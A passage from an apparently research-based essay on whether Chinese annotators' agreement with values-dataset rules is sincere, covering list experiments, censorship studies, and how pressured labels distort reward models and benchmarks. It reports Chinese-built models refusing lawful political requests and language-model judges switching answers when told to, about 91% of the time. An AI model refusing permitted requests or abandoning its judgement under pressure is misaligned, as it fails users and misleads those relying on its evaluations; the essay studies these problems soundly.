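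On politically sensitive questions, a lack of opinion could raise agreement instead of lowering it, because annotators who have no view of their own can give the official one. Someone who has never thought about whether young people should pursue communist ideals may mark the rule acceptable because it sounds familiar, without being committed to it or secretly disagreeing with it. If many annotators are like this, the gap between public and private opinion is the wrong thing to look for, at least until they have had a chance to think about the question.

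### Why consistency tests miss falsification

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether annotators answer consistently when they see an item again later, when its wording or the order of its options changes, and when several items concern the same value. Answers that reflect genuine preferences should usually pass these tests.

An annotator who always gives the official answer will pass these tests too. The official position on one-party government will be the same next month, and the annotator will recognize it in different words and choose it whether it is listed first or last. Answers to related items will also be consistent, because they all follow the official framework. By these tests, the annotator has a genuine preference of the strongest kind. A sincere supporter who is less practised at recognizing the official answer might do worse.

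The tests look for people who don't know what they think, so they can miss someone who knowingly gives a false answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that consistency checks cannot detect annotators who interpret a criterion in an unintended way but apply their interpretation consistently. A person who answers "What should I say?" instead of "What do you think?" is doing this. To detect differences in interpretation, the researchers suggest comparing groups statistically and interviewing annotators about how they understand the task. But if every group gives the official answer, the comparison will show no difference, and annotators would have to reveal their dissent to an interviewer.

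Filtering out inconsistent annotators can even make the problem worse. Suppose 100 annotators judge a political rule twice, in two different wordings:

- 40 sincerely support the official position and accept the rule both times.
- 36 privately reject it but accept the rule both times.
- 24 feel free to answer honestly but have no settled view, so they answer at random.

On either wording alone, about 88 of the 100 annotators accept the rule (40 + 36 + 12). Of the 24 undecided annotators, about 12 will contradict themselves across the two wordings, 6 will accept the rule twice and 6 will reject it twice. If the dataset maker removes the 12 who contradicted themselves, the dataset loses candid people and keeps everyone who was hiding an opinion. Of the remaining 88, 82 accept the rule, or 93%. Apparent support has risen by five points, although only 40% of the original group sincerely supports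 the rule.

### Sincere opinions under censorship

Even if a dataset maker could remove all fear and confusion and record exactly what each annotator thinks, the labels might still depend on what the annotators had been able to read. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, measured how much opinions depend on such access in an experiment with students at two universities in Beijing.

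They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around China's internet censorship. They then gave about two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, free access to such a tool for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read blocked foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign news sites and then with four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The answers were easy to find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

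Access alone changed little. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never activated it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading either. But once the quizzes began, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that censorship works partly because people don't look for censored information.

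By April 2017, the students with both access and encouragement knew more and held different opinions. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than unexposed students' on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 21.3%, which implies averages of about 5.8 and 7.4. They also rated the government's economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower, and were more likely to say that both the economic and the political system needed fundamental change. A group that received the encouragement but not the tool barely differed from the control group, so the researchers' apparent approval of foreign news does not explain the result.

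The students' earlier support appears to have been mostly sincere. At the start of Chen and Yang's study, 68.9% of students asked directly did not agree with the statement "I completely trust the central government of China", and a list experiment gave 69.7%. The margin of error leaves room for some concealment, and students at a university known as China's most liberal may be unusually candid. Chen and Yang report no list experiment from the end of the study, so some of the later criticism could come from students speaking more openly rather than changing their minds. Still, most students had already declined to express complete trust, so the group had limited reason to become more candid 18 months later.

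The students became better informed about censored events, but their forecasts of economic growth in the United States became less accurate, and they ended up slightly too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market. They had also read mainly one foreign newspaper, so their later opinions cannot simply be treated as the true ones. The experiment shows that some of their trust depended on not having read certain things, but it does not show how much trust a fully informed person would have.

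### Support that depends on other people's support

Opinions can also depend on what people believe others think. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous Popularity*, tested this in four surveys in Russia in 2020 and 2021, when about two-thirds of Russians said they supported Vladimir Putin. This was a clear majority but low for him, so the researchers could truthfully present his support as either strong or weak. Some respondents read that a strong and stable majority supported him. Others read that only two-thirds did, the lowest level in recent years. A control group read neither. All respondents then said how much they supported him.

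The favourable description made no significant difference. The unfavourable one lowered support by 6 to 11 percentage points, mostly by moving people from "mainly support" to "mainly do not support". The share who completely supported Putin hardly changed.

There are two possible explanations. Some people may have come to think less of Putin, for instance because they had taken his popularity as a sign of competence, or because they like to agree with those around them. Others may have disliked him all along and felt safer saying so. To distinguish the two, Buckley and colleagues followed the description with a list experiment in their largest survey, of about 16,300 people. If people had only become more candid, the direct answers should have changed and the list estimate should have stayed the same. But the unfavourable description lowered support by 11 points in the direct question and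 by 12 points in the list experiment.

Artificial deflation is less of a problem here than in estimates of Putin's overall popularity. Every group saw the same lists, so an undercount that affected all groups equally would cancel out when the researchers compared them. Buckley and colleagues excluded about 11% of respondents because their counts did not fit their direct answers, but the fall was 13 points without this exclusion, according to their 2022 working paper of the same title.

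The result is good evidence of a sincere change of opinion, with two reservations. The fall in the list estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so greater candour could explain part of the fall in the direct answers. The comparison also assumes that people answered the list question honestly. If some opponents of Putin had included him in their list count out of caution, the unfavourable description could have made them more candid on both questions.

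Fisman and colleagues found that beliefs about other people may also affect what Chinese citizens are willing to tell the government. During the consultation on "national sentiments", they showed online participants one-minute videos for or against the draft law, then offered to pass on their comments anonymously. Without a video, 11.4% of participants wrote comments critical of the draft. A critical video raised this by 6.6 points, and a nationalist video lowered it by 4.8.

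In a smaller follow-up, participants who watched a nationalist video were also told to what extent earlier participants considered opposition to the law unpatriotic. The emotional version of the video had been more effective than the calm one, but it then lost its advantage. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the videos had worked largely by changing what viewers thought others believed. Their main measure was willingness to send a comment, so the experiment shows a change in public expression but doesn't establish whether private opinion changed.

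### Should endorsement of this kind count?

Philosophers call a similar problem adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people adjust to fit the options they have. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that people who live with deprivation may come to want little, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are well off. The Beijing students' lack of interest in foreign news resembles an adaptive preference, since they had rarely been able to read it.

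One response is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when someone lacks a fact, such as a student who has never heard of a protest. It works less well when a person's values have changed through oppression, habit or deliberate choice, because the later values need not be better or worse informed than the earlier ones. There is no agreed way to decide which influences on a person's values are legitimate.

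Discounting sincere opinions also carries a risk. A developer who overrides what Chinese annotators say in favour of what they would supposedly think with better news sources could end up writing the developer's own values into the dataset. People everywhere form their values from limited information and under the influence of their neighbours, so disqualifying opinions for either reason would leave few.

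A dataset that describes what people currently think should count sincere endorsement in full, whatever produced it. A student who trusts the government because of censorship does trust it, and is not falsifying a preference. The dataset's makers can fairly report that opinion as long as they also report the conditions in which people formed it.

The case is different when a developer treats endorsement as a reason for a model to promote the official position. An authority that controls what people read, or how popular its policies appear, can help create the agreement that the developer then cites to support that position. The more the agreement depends on that control, the less weight it deserves. The students' trust fell by about a fifth after they read foreign news for a few minutes a week, which suggests that part of it depended on censorship and that much of it might survive further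 exposure. Annotators' labels cannot be used to measure either part.

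## What does a model learn from labels given under pressure?

To train a chatbot on human feedback (RLHF), developers usually first train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns only from the annotators' recorded choices, so it scores the official answer just as highly when they chose it out of caution as when they meant it.

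### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which is that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

which is the log-odds of choosing A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, a study of unreliable preference labels, gives the quantity that training minimizes for each comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability. With enough similar comparisons, this quantity is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the annotators' choices.

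Suppose annotators compare a response that supports the official position with one that questions it. The table shows the formula's results for the three populations in the earlier model of annotation under pressure. In each population, 95% publicly choose the supportive response.

| Population | Privately prefer the official response | Gap if everyone were honest | Gap learned from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
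| Sincere consensus | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Divided opinion | 60% | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Majority dissent | 30% | −0.85 | 2.94 |

Pressure makes a slight preference look very strong in the divided population. In the population where most people dissent, it reverses the sign of the reward gap, so the reward model favours the response that most people privately reject. Keeping only the majority label of three annotators widens the gap further, to 4.92, because 99.3% of those labels support the official response.

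A reversed sign can do more harm than an exaggerated gap. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a larger penalty weight, β, makes the scores affect it less. In theory, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(gap/β). If the chatbot initially gives both responses equally often and β is 0.1, an honest gap of 0.41 already makes it choose the official response about 98% of the time, so exaggerating the gap to 2.94 can add little. But with an honest gap of −0.85, it would choose that response about 0.02% of the time, whereas the labels given under pressure make it choose that response almost always.

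The usual test of a reward model would not reveal the error. Developers set aside some comparisons and measure held-out accuracy, the share in which the model gives a higher score to the response the annotator chose. In all three populations, a reward model that always favours the official response scores 95%. Its accuracy against private opinion would be 95%, 60% and 30%. In the last population, a reward model that always favoured the response most people privately prefer would score 5% on the held-out labels, and the developer would probably discard it.

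### Pressure and random mistakes

Random mistakes have a different effect because they occur in both directions. If 30% of annotators prefer the official response and a random 20% of all labels are wrong, 38% of the labels will favour it (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20). The gap shrinks from −0.85 to −0.49, but it keeps its sign as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Pressure moves labels only towards the official response, so in the same population the sign reverses once about 29% of dissenters hide their opinion.

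Collecting more labels doesn't help either. Random mistakes average out as the dataset grows, but adding labels given under pressure only makes the estimate of 2.94 more precise.

A developer who knew the share of dissenters who hide their opinion, f, could calculate private support for the official response from public support, q, as (q − f) / (1 − f). But when q is 95%, small errors in f change the estimate substantially. Private support is 67% if f is 85%, and 50% if f is 90%.

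### Welfare benefits and trust in officials

The calculations so far treat pressure as equal for every comparison. If it is stronger for some people or subjects than others, it can also create false patterns, as Li and colleagues found when they studied trust in Chinese county officials. They asked whether welfare recipients trusted these officials more, as they would if welfare had increased support for the government.

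When interviewers asked about trust directly, people who received health insurance, pension insurance or payments from a rural pension scheme were significantly more likely to express trust. In the list experiment, the relationship was negative but not significant for health insurance (p = 0.127) and close to zero for both kinds of pension. Higher household income was associated with significantly lower trust.

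For example, suppose 25% of pension recipients and 25% of non-recipients trust officials. If 30% of distrustful recipients claim to trust officials, but only 10% of distrustful non-recipients do, expressed trust will be 47.5% among recipients and 32.5% among non-recipients. The pension will appear to raise trust by 15 points although it has no effect. If the 30% and 10% were swapped, the pension would appear to lower trust by the same amount.

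The direct questions made the benefits look more effective than they were. Li and colleagues could not predict the direction of this error from earlier research on who overstates their trust. Wealthier and better-educated people seemed to overstate it more often, and they had gained less from the expansion of welfare, which should have made the benefits look less effective. But the evidence on age was contradictory, and age mattered because some programmes mainly helped older people.

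The direct answers and the list came from different surveys, so comparing them is not conclusive on its own. But Li and colleagues also followed the same people over time using only direct answers, which cancels out any tendency to overstate trust that stays constant for each person. The estimated effect of the rural pension scheme was again close to zero. Artificial deflation would also cancel out if it affected recipients and non-recipients equally.

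The error can also hide a real relationship. In Li and colleagues' reanalysis of a survey from Sri Lanka, the list experiment supported the hypothesis that Tamils with personal or family links to rebel groups were more likely to have suffered sexual violence during the war, but the direct answers showed no such pattern.

Reward models may be vulnerable to the same problem, although this is an inference from survey research, and Li and colleagues did not test it. A reward model learns which features of a response predict the annotators' choices. If annotators are candid about criticism of a bus company but guarded about criticism of a national leader, the model may learn to score responses lower when they criticize leaders. It could then do the same on questions that no annotator saw, for example by giving a low score to an accurate answer about a leader's failed policy.

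The direction would be just as hard to predict. Some cautious annotators might choose the response that praises the government, which would teach a model to sound loyal. Others might teach it to be evasive by choosing a response that declines to discuss politics, because nobody is likely to reproach them for that choice.

### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

To test how much damage bad labels do, Wenbin Wu took about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot responses published by the AI company Anthropic and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two small reward models on the altered data. One model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the other's halved at about 33%.

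Accuracy fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, the gap between the two responses' scores is 2.20. Swapping 20% of the labels reduces the apparent preference to 74% and the gap to 1.05, less than half its original size. The same response still scores higher, and accuracy measures only which one does.

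These figures come from a test set that Wu left uncorrupted. When annotators label under pressure, the test labels contain the same error as the training labels, so accuracy might not fall. In the divided population, pressure would raise accuracy from 60% to 95%.

The reward model's own scores didn't reveal the problem either. Wu had a chatbot write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. With half the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen responses no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's scores for its choices kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

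The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps prevented the reward models from learning almost anything, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps had much less effect. Pressure may be concentrated on particular subjects, which is a reason not to treat Wu's thresholds as a safe level of insincere labelling. The reward models were also much smaller than those companies typically use, and larger ones may be less affected by wrong labels.

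Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but the tests required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. A developer whose annotators all work under the same pressure has no clean reference.

### Annotators who didn't notice a swap

In another experiment, Wu asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two chatbot responses in 20 comparisons each. After four of each worker's comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Workers failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. In about a fifth of all the cases, their explanation drew on the response they had not chosen.

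The experiment gives another reason to distrust written justifications, since people can sincerely defend a choice they never made. Like the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found, it also suggests that some annotators have no firm opinion of a chatbot's response. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the workers had chosen, and it didn't involve social pressure. Its subjects included why Lucifer is called the morning star, and people may remember their position on one-party government better. In earlier research that Wu cites, participants immediately noticed between a third and a half of such reversals when the subject was a moral or political attitude.

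Replacing annotators with language models might not remove the effects of pressure. Wu also had fifteen models, most of them now superseded, choose between responses. The models usually switched when the experimenter told them that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested correctly, the median switch rate was 91%.

### What C-VARC taught two language models

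Wu and colleagues used C-VARC to write example conversations and trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate them. They did not use it to train a reward model.

A larger Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acted as the teacher. For one set of 5,000 examples, it wrote user questions based on an abstract value, such as integrity. For the other set, it also received a specific C-VARC rule. The teacher then answered every question without seeing the value or the rule, and the smaller models learned only from the questions and answers.

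Wu and colleagues tested the results on the Chinese moral benchmark from *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024). Each question describes a situation and offers three actions. Half ask for the most appropriate action and half for the least appropriate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

| Model | Training | Overall | Most appropriate | Least appropriate |
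|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 81.50 | 86.77 | 76.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | Values only | 83.12 | 86.40 | 79.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Values and C-VARC rules | 86.09 | 86.93 | 85.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.89 | 84.99 | 40.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Values only | 53.13 | 85.93 | 20.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Values and C-VARC rules | 65.95 | 86.56 | 45.34 |

Compared with training on values only, adding the rules raised the overall score by 2.97 points for Qwen and 12.82 for Llama, and scores improved in every run. Most of Llama's gain arose because training on values only lowered its score by almost 10 points. Training with the rules raised it about 3 points above its score before training.

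Nearly all the improvement was on questions about the least appropriate action. On questions about the most appropriate action, the rules added only 0.53 and 0.63 points. After training on values only, Llama answered just 20% of the "least appropriate" questions correctly, which is worse than the 33% or so expected from guessing. It probably often overlooked the word "least" and picked a good action. Some of the 12.82-point gain may therefore reflect better reading of the question rather than better knowledge of Chinese values.

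C-VARC's annotators influenced this training only indirectly. They helped decide which rules entered the corpus and how to word some of them, and the rules influenced the questions, but the teacher wrote every answer. In a further test on Qwen, giving the teacher the rule again while it answered brought no overall improvement. The gains are evidence that specific rules lead to more useful training questions than abstract values do. They would be the same whether or not the annotators privately liked the rules.

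The smaller models may also have learned political restrictions from their teacher. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, describes 2025 research by Naseh and colleagues on an earlier DeepSeek model, R1. They found that R1 avoided politically charged questions in several languages and that models trained on its output did the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may behave differently, but if it also avoids such questions, a student model could learn to avoid them even when the annotators' rules were sincere.

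### How independent is the benchmark?

A higher benchmark score means a model gives more of the answers the benchmark's makers consider correct. If those answers and the training data are based on the same authorities, a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has learned what people in China value.

CMoralEval and C-VARC share some of these sources. Yu and colleagues took most of CMoralEval's situations from 833 episodes of *Observations on Morality*, a programme on the state broadcaster CCTV, and others from academic papers and newspapers, including *People's Daily*. That newspaper also supplied about 3% of C-VARC's initial rules. CMoralEval's categories draw on Confucian ethics and national moral initiatives. ChatGPT-3.5 helped to draft the answers, and fifteen students and three experts checked them, testing whether wrong answers breached one of five fixed principles, among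 them filial piety and diligence. Yu and colleagues describe the students as "demonstrating inherent adherence to moral norms".

The texts overlap only slightly, so the models probably didn't simply memorize the benchmark's answers. The larger problem is that both datasets measure conformity to a set of approved values. If annotators privately disagreed with those values, neither the training data nor the benchmark would show it.

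CMoralEval also contains little on the subjects where pressure is likely to be strongest. Its five categories are family, social, professional, internet and personal morality, and none covers the political system. It covers 28% of C-VARC's 50 derived values by Wu and colleagues' own count, which is generous. Most of its questions probably concern conduct that people would judge the same way in private.

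### Political answers from models built in China

Models from different countries answer political questions differently. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released in 2023 and 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, the four models built in China refused to answer between 10% and 60% of them, while the five built elsewhere refused at most 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it.

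Such differences can't safely be attributed to annotators, because they have several other plausible causes. One is the text that models learn from before any annotator rates their answers. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report that about 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a large open training dataset closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. When they gave Meta's Llama 2 further training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, although no annotator had expressed a preference for those answers.

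Regulation is another possible cause of refusals. China's rules require AI services to uphold the core socialist values, and many services must pass a security assessment before release. According to an official report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, cited by Pan and Xu, companies had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. These systems can block an answer regardless of the score a reward model would give it. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the low rate.

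Comparisons by country also depend on which models researchers choose. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). The increase disappeared when they left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

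The stronger evidence comes from asking each model for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government between requests. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned another country or an invented place. They also refused requests for help mobilizing people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the mobilization supported the government.

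Annotators who hid their dissent by choosing the most pro-government response would have little reason to reject a rally in the government's favour, so they would not obviously produce this last result. A rule against organizing crowds would explain it better. Developers could build such a rule into a filter or have annotators apply it, but those annotators would be following a guideline, not misreporting their opinions.

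## How can a dataset builder test whether agreement is sincere?

To find out whether annotators' agreement is sincere, a dataset builder needs answers that people gave under less pressure. The builder can ask a sample of the population about some of the same rules, randomly vary how well each person's answer is hidden, and measure how far support falls when answers are better hidden.

### Choosing the claim and the rules

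The builder should first write down what the labels record: whether annotators endorse a rule, whether it is the norm where they live, or whether it conforms to a guideline. Only a claim about endorsement needs a test of sincerity. A builder who claims only that the rules conform to a guideline would do better to check whether annotators agree on the rare rules that breach it.

The next step is to sort the rules by how much social pressure could affect people's answers about them. Blair and colleagues suggest checking these judgements with surveys and focus groups that ask people who they think will see their answers and what those readers want.

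The test should include several high-risk rules and one or two low-risk ones, such as a rule against cheating customers. If a low-risk rule shows a large gap between open and hidden answers, the method is probably flawed.

Testing more rules raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one significant gap even if everyone is honest (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The builder should therefore decide in advance whether to judge each rule separately or average the gaps over a category. An average is more precise, but it can hide a large gap on two rules if the gaps on the other eight are small.

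### Five groups of respondents

The respondents should be a representative sample of the population the dataset describes, and should not include anyone who worked on it. Annotators have already learned from their training which answers the project expects. The builder assigns each respondent at random to one of five groups:

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Identified direct question | Say whether they agree with the rule, under their own name or account |
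| Anonymous direct question | Answer the same question with no name or account attached |
| Short list | Count how many of four harmless statements they agree with |
| List with the rule | Count agreement with the same four statements plus the rule |
| List with a placebo | Count agreement with the same four statements plus another harmless one |

The identified group should work under conditions close to the annotators', with the same instructions and kind of reviewer. If support is lower in the anonymous group, attaching a name affects what people say. If the list estimate is lower still, some people may be hiding their opinion even when anonymous.

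To measure artificial deflation with the placebo list, the builder also needs to ask the anonymous group directly about the placebo statement. The placebo should be about as popular as the rule, because deflation may grow with a statement's popularity.

### How many people the test needs

Forty annotators are far too few. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the builder splits the forty into two groups of 20, the standard error of the list estimate is

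√(0.9² / 20 + 0.9² / 20) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting insincerity only if it shifted support by about 80 points.

To detect a 15-point shift with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × 0.9² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 565

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This is enough to compare a list estimate with a direct answer, but not to correct it for deflation. If the placebo has its own set of harmless statements and its own control group, subtracting its gap doubles the variance, and each group needs about 1,130 people.

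Using the same harmless statements for both lists avoids most of this cost. Let C, T and P be the average counts for the short list, the list with the rule and the list with the placebo, and let D be the share who agree with the placebo when asked directly. The list estimate for the rule is T − C, and deflation is D − (P − C). Adding the two gives

corrected support = T − P + D

The short list cancels out, so the correction adds only the error in the direct answers. This raises the required sample size from 565 to about 640 people per group. The short list is still worth including because it shows how large the deflation was and whether the harmless statements worked as intended.

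The builder can also ask every respondent about the rule directly and combine the answers with the list results. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes a check based on people who openly admit to a sensitive opinion. Among these people, the list estimate of how many hold the opinion should be 100%. With 800 such people, the check has 80% power to detect inconsistent answers from about 20% of them. If only 5% of people in a country openly reject an official position, finding 800 of them would take 16,000 respondents.

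### From a result to a decision

Suppose a builder tests the rule about communist ideals with 700 people in each group, or 3,500 in all. Before collecting any data, the builder decides to describe the rule as privately endorsed only if the 95% confidence interval for the overstatement lies entirely below 10 points, and to withdraw the claim if the interval lies entirely above 10 points. The table shows two invented results.

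| | Clear result | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|
| Identified direct support | 95% | 95% |
| Anonymous direct support | 88% | 93% |
| List estimate | 56% | 72% |
| Deflation measured by the placebo | 6 points | 14 points |
| Corrected support | 62% | 86% |
| Overstatement when identified | 33 points | 9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 23 to 43 points | −1 to 19 points |

In the clear case, the builder should stop presenting the label as a shared private value. The rule can stay in the dataset as a record of the official position, or of a norm if separate evidence supports that. The builder could also replace the single label with the estimated distribution, since 62% is still a majority. The published description should put the gap beside the agreement score, for example, "Kappa 0.81; support overstated by 33 points (95% interval 23 to 43)." It should also describe the sample and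 give the list wording and placebo result so that others can judge the correction.

The ambiguous result is consistent with both complete honesty and a fifth of the population hiding dissent. The builder would be wrong to report that the test "found no significant falsification" and keep the claim that the value is privately endorsed. Under the rule set in advance, the builder must drop the claim and should mark the question as unresolved.

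A larger survey might settle the question. If there were no overstatement, about 1,430 people per group would give the builder an 80% chance of ruling out an overstatement of 10 points or more. But if the true overstatement were 9 points, the same test would take roughly 143,000 people per group, and it would be cheaper to make a weaker claim.

Even a gap of zero would not prove sincerity, since some people may be just as guarded when answering the list. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used a double list experiment, explains that researchers can't test for this statistically because they observe neither a person's answer to the sensitive item nor the truth.

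### Why lists cannot correct individual labels

A list experiment doesn't reveal who accepts a rule, so a builder who learns that a third of people overstate their support still can't tell which annotators' labels to change.

Testing every rule separately isn't practical either. C-VARC's annotators checked 36,000 rules. Testing each one with lists given to two groups of 565 people would require about 41 million answers, even without placebos. The builder also can't apply one rule's gap to related rules, since people may hide their opinion of one-party government but speak freely about local officials.

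### Labels hidden by a die

Randomized response could supply usable labels for individual items. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political researchers, describes a survey in Nigeria that asked people whether they had known any militants. Respondents rolled a die while the interviewer looked away. They said "no" if they rolled a one, said "yes" if they rolled a six, and otherwise told the truth.

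An annotator comparing two chatbot responses could privately roll a die and choose response A on a one, response B on a six, and the response they really prefer on any other number. The recorded label is then the opposite of their real preference with probability u = 1/6. Everyone knows this probability, but only the annotator knows whether a particular label was flipped.

Training on these labels without a correction would weaken the preferences the model learns. If 30% of annotators prefer the official response, about 37% of the labels will favour it, and the reward model will learn a score gap of −0.55 instead of −0.85. The developer can correct this by changing the training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize:

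corrected loss = [(1 − u) × loss(recorded label) − u × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2u)

Suppose a reward model scores response A 1.5 points above response B. The ordinary loss is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B. With u at 1/6, the corrected losses are −0.17 and 2.08. An annotator who really prefers A records A five times in six, so the average corrected loss is 5/6 × (−0.17) + 1/6 × 2.08, or about 0.20, the same as the ordinary loss from an honest label.

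Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use the same correction apart from a constant factor. They prove that flipping multiplies the bound on the reward model's error by 1 / (1 − 2u), and that no equally private method can do much better. Their proof covers a simplified reward model, linear in known features, and they tested it on synthetic data. To keep the error the same, a developer needs 1 / (1 − 2u)² times as many labels. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of annotators dissent.

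| Flip probability | Error multiplied by | Labels needed, multiplied by | Chance that a dissenting label is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 68% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 56% |
| 2/5 | 5 | 25 | 39% |

Protection weakens when one person labels many items on the same subject. If an annotator's recorded answers show dissent on eight of ten political comparisons, with u at 1/6, that pattern is 5⁶, or 15,625, times as likely to come from someone who actually dissents on all ten as from someone who dissents on none. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise finds that randomized response loses much of its usefulness when it must protect people who each contribute many labels. Keeping the protection of a single label across all ten would require a flip probability of about 0.46 and 155 times as many labels. It would be better to give each person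 only one or two sensitive items.

The flips also lower agreement. If annotators use both labels equally often, a kappa of 0.81 falls to 0.36 when u is 1/6. The builder has to correct the published score for this, and can't penalize individual annotators for disagreeing with their colleagues.

### Protection before or after collection

The die helps only if annotators flip the labels before anyone else sees them. Much of the research on private preference data deals with a different risk, that someone could work out a person's label from the finished model.

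In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) applied randomized response to World Values Survey data. This could not have made respondents more candid, because they had already answered and the researchers had already combined their answers into one label per question.

Their results do suggest how much randomization a model can tolerate. In a further test, on a dataset of opinions from many countries, they measured how closely a model's answers matched the distribution of human answers, with 1 as a perfect match. Training without privacy raised the score from 0.686 to 0.843. With strong privacy, which changes about 52% of labels on a four-option question, the score reached 0.748, and with weaker privacy, which changes about 2%, it reached 0.836.

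*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds the randomness during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Most of the time the method pushes the chatbot slightly harder than usual towards the preferred response, and otherwise it pushes the other way, so that the average is correct. The developer still holds the true labels, so an annotator who fears the employer has no reason to feel safer. But applying the corrected loss above to labels that annotators have already flipped leads to the same DPO updates, so a developer could get the same result without seeing the true labels.

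### When annotators do not trust the die

Annotators can ignore the die if they suspect a trick or dislike recording dissent that a colleague might take as real. Suppose 30% of annotators always choose the official response, while the others follow the die and 30% of them honestly prefer that response. About 56% of labels will then favour the official response. The correction will put support at 58% when the true figure is 30%, so the reward model will again favour the response that most people reject.

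The builder can detect when many annotators ignore the die, because at least a sixth of labels should go against the official position even if everyone sincerely supports it. If only 5% do, many annotators are not following the instructions. But in the example, 44% of labels go against it, so this check finds no problem. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies labels that are both randomized for privacy and corrupted, but the builder can't infer from the labels alone how many annotators ignored the die.

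Annotators will probably trust a physical die that they roll in private more than a random number from their employer's software. Practice rolls, which the Nigerian survey used, may also help. EGAP warns that respondents may still not feel anonymous.

### Asking about others and asking abroad

A builder can ask annotators what share of people in their city would privately agree with a rule, which is much cheaper than surveying thousands of people. Annotators reveal less about themselves this way than by giving their own view. If they estimate 60% for a rule that 95% of annotators accept, the rule deserves a closer look. But people can badly misjudge one another's views, as the men in the Riyadh experiment did on women's work. A cautious annotator may also avoid suggesting that others disagree with the state.

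When annotators at home answer differently from people from the same country who live abroad, the two groups may sincerely disagree. Emigrants may have left because they disliked the government, and living elsewhere may have changed their opinions. If 70% of people at home and 40% of emigrants sincerely support a policy, the comparison will show a 30-point gap even if everyone answers honestly.

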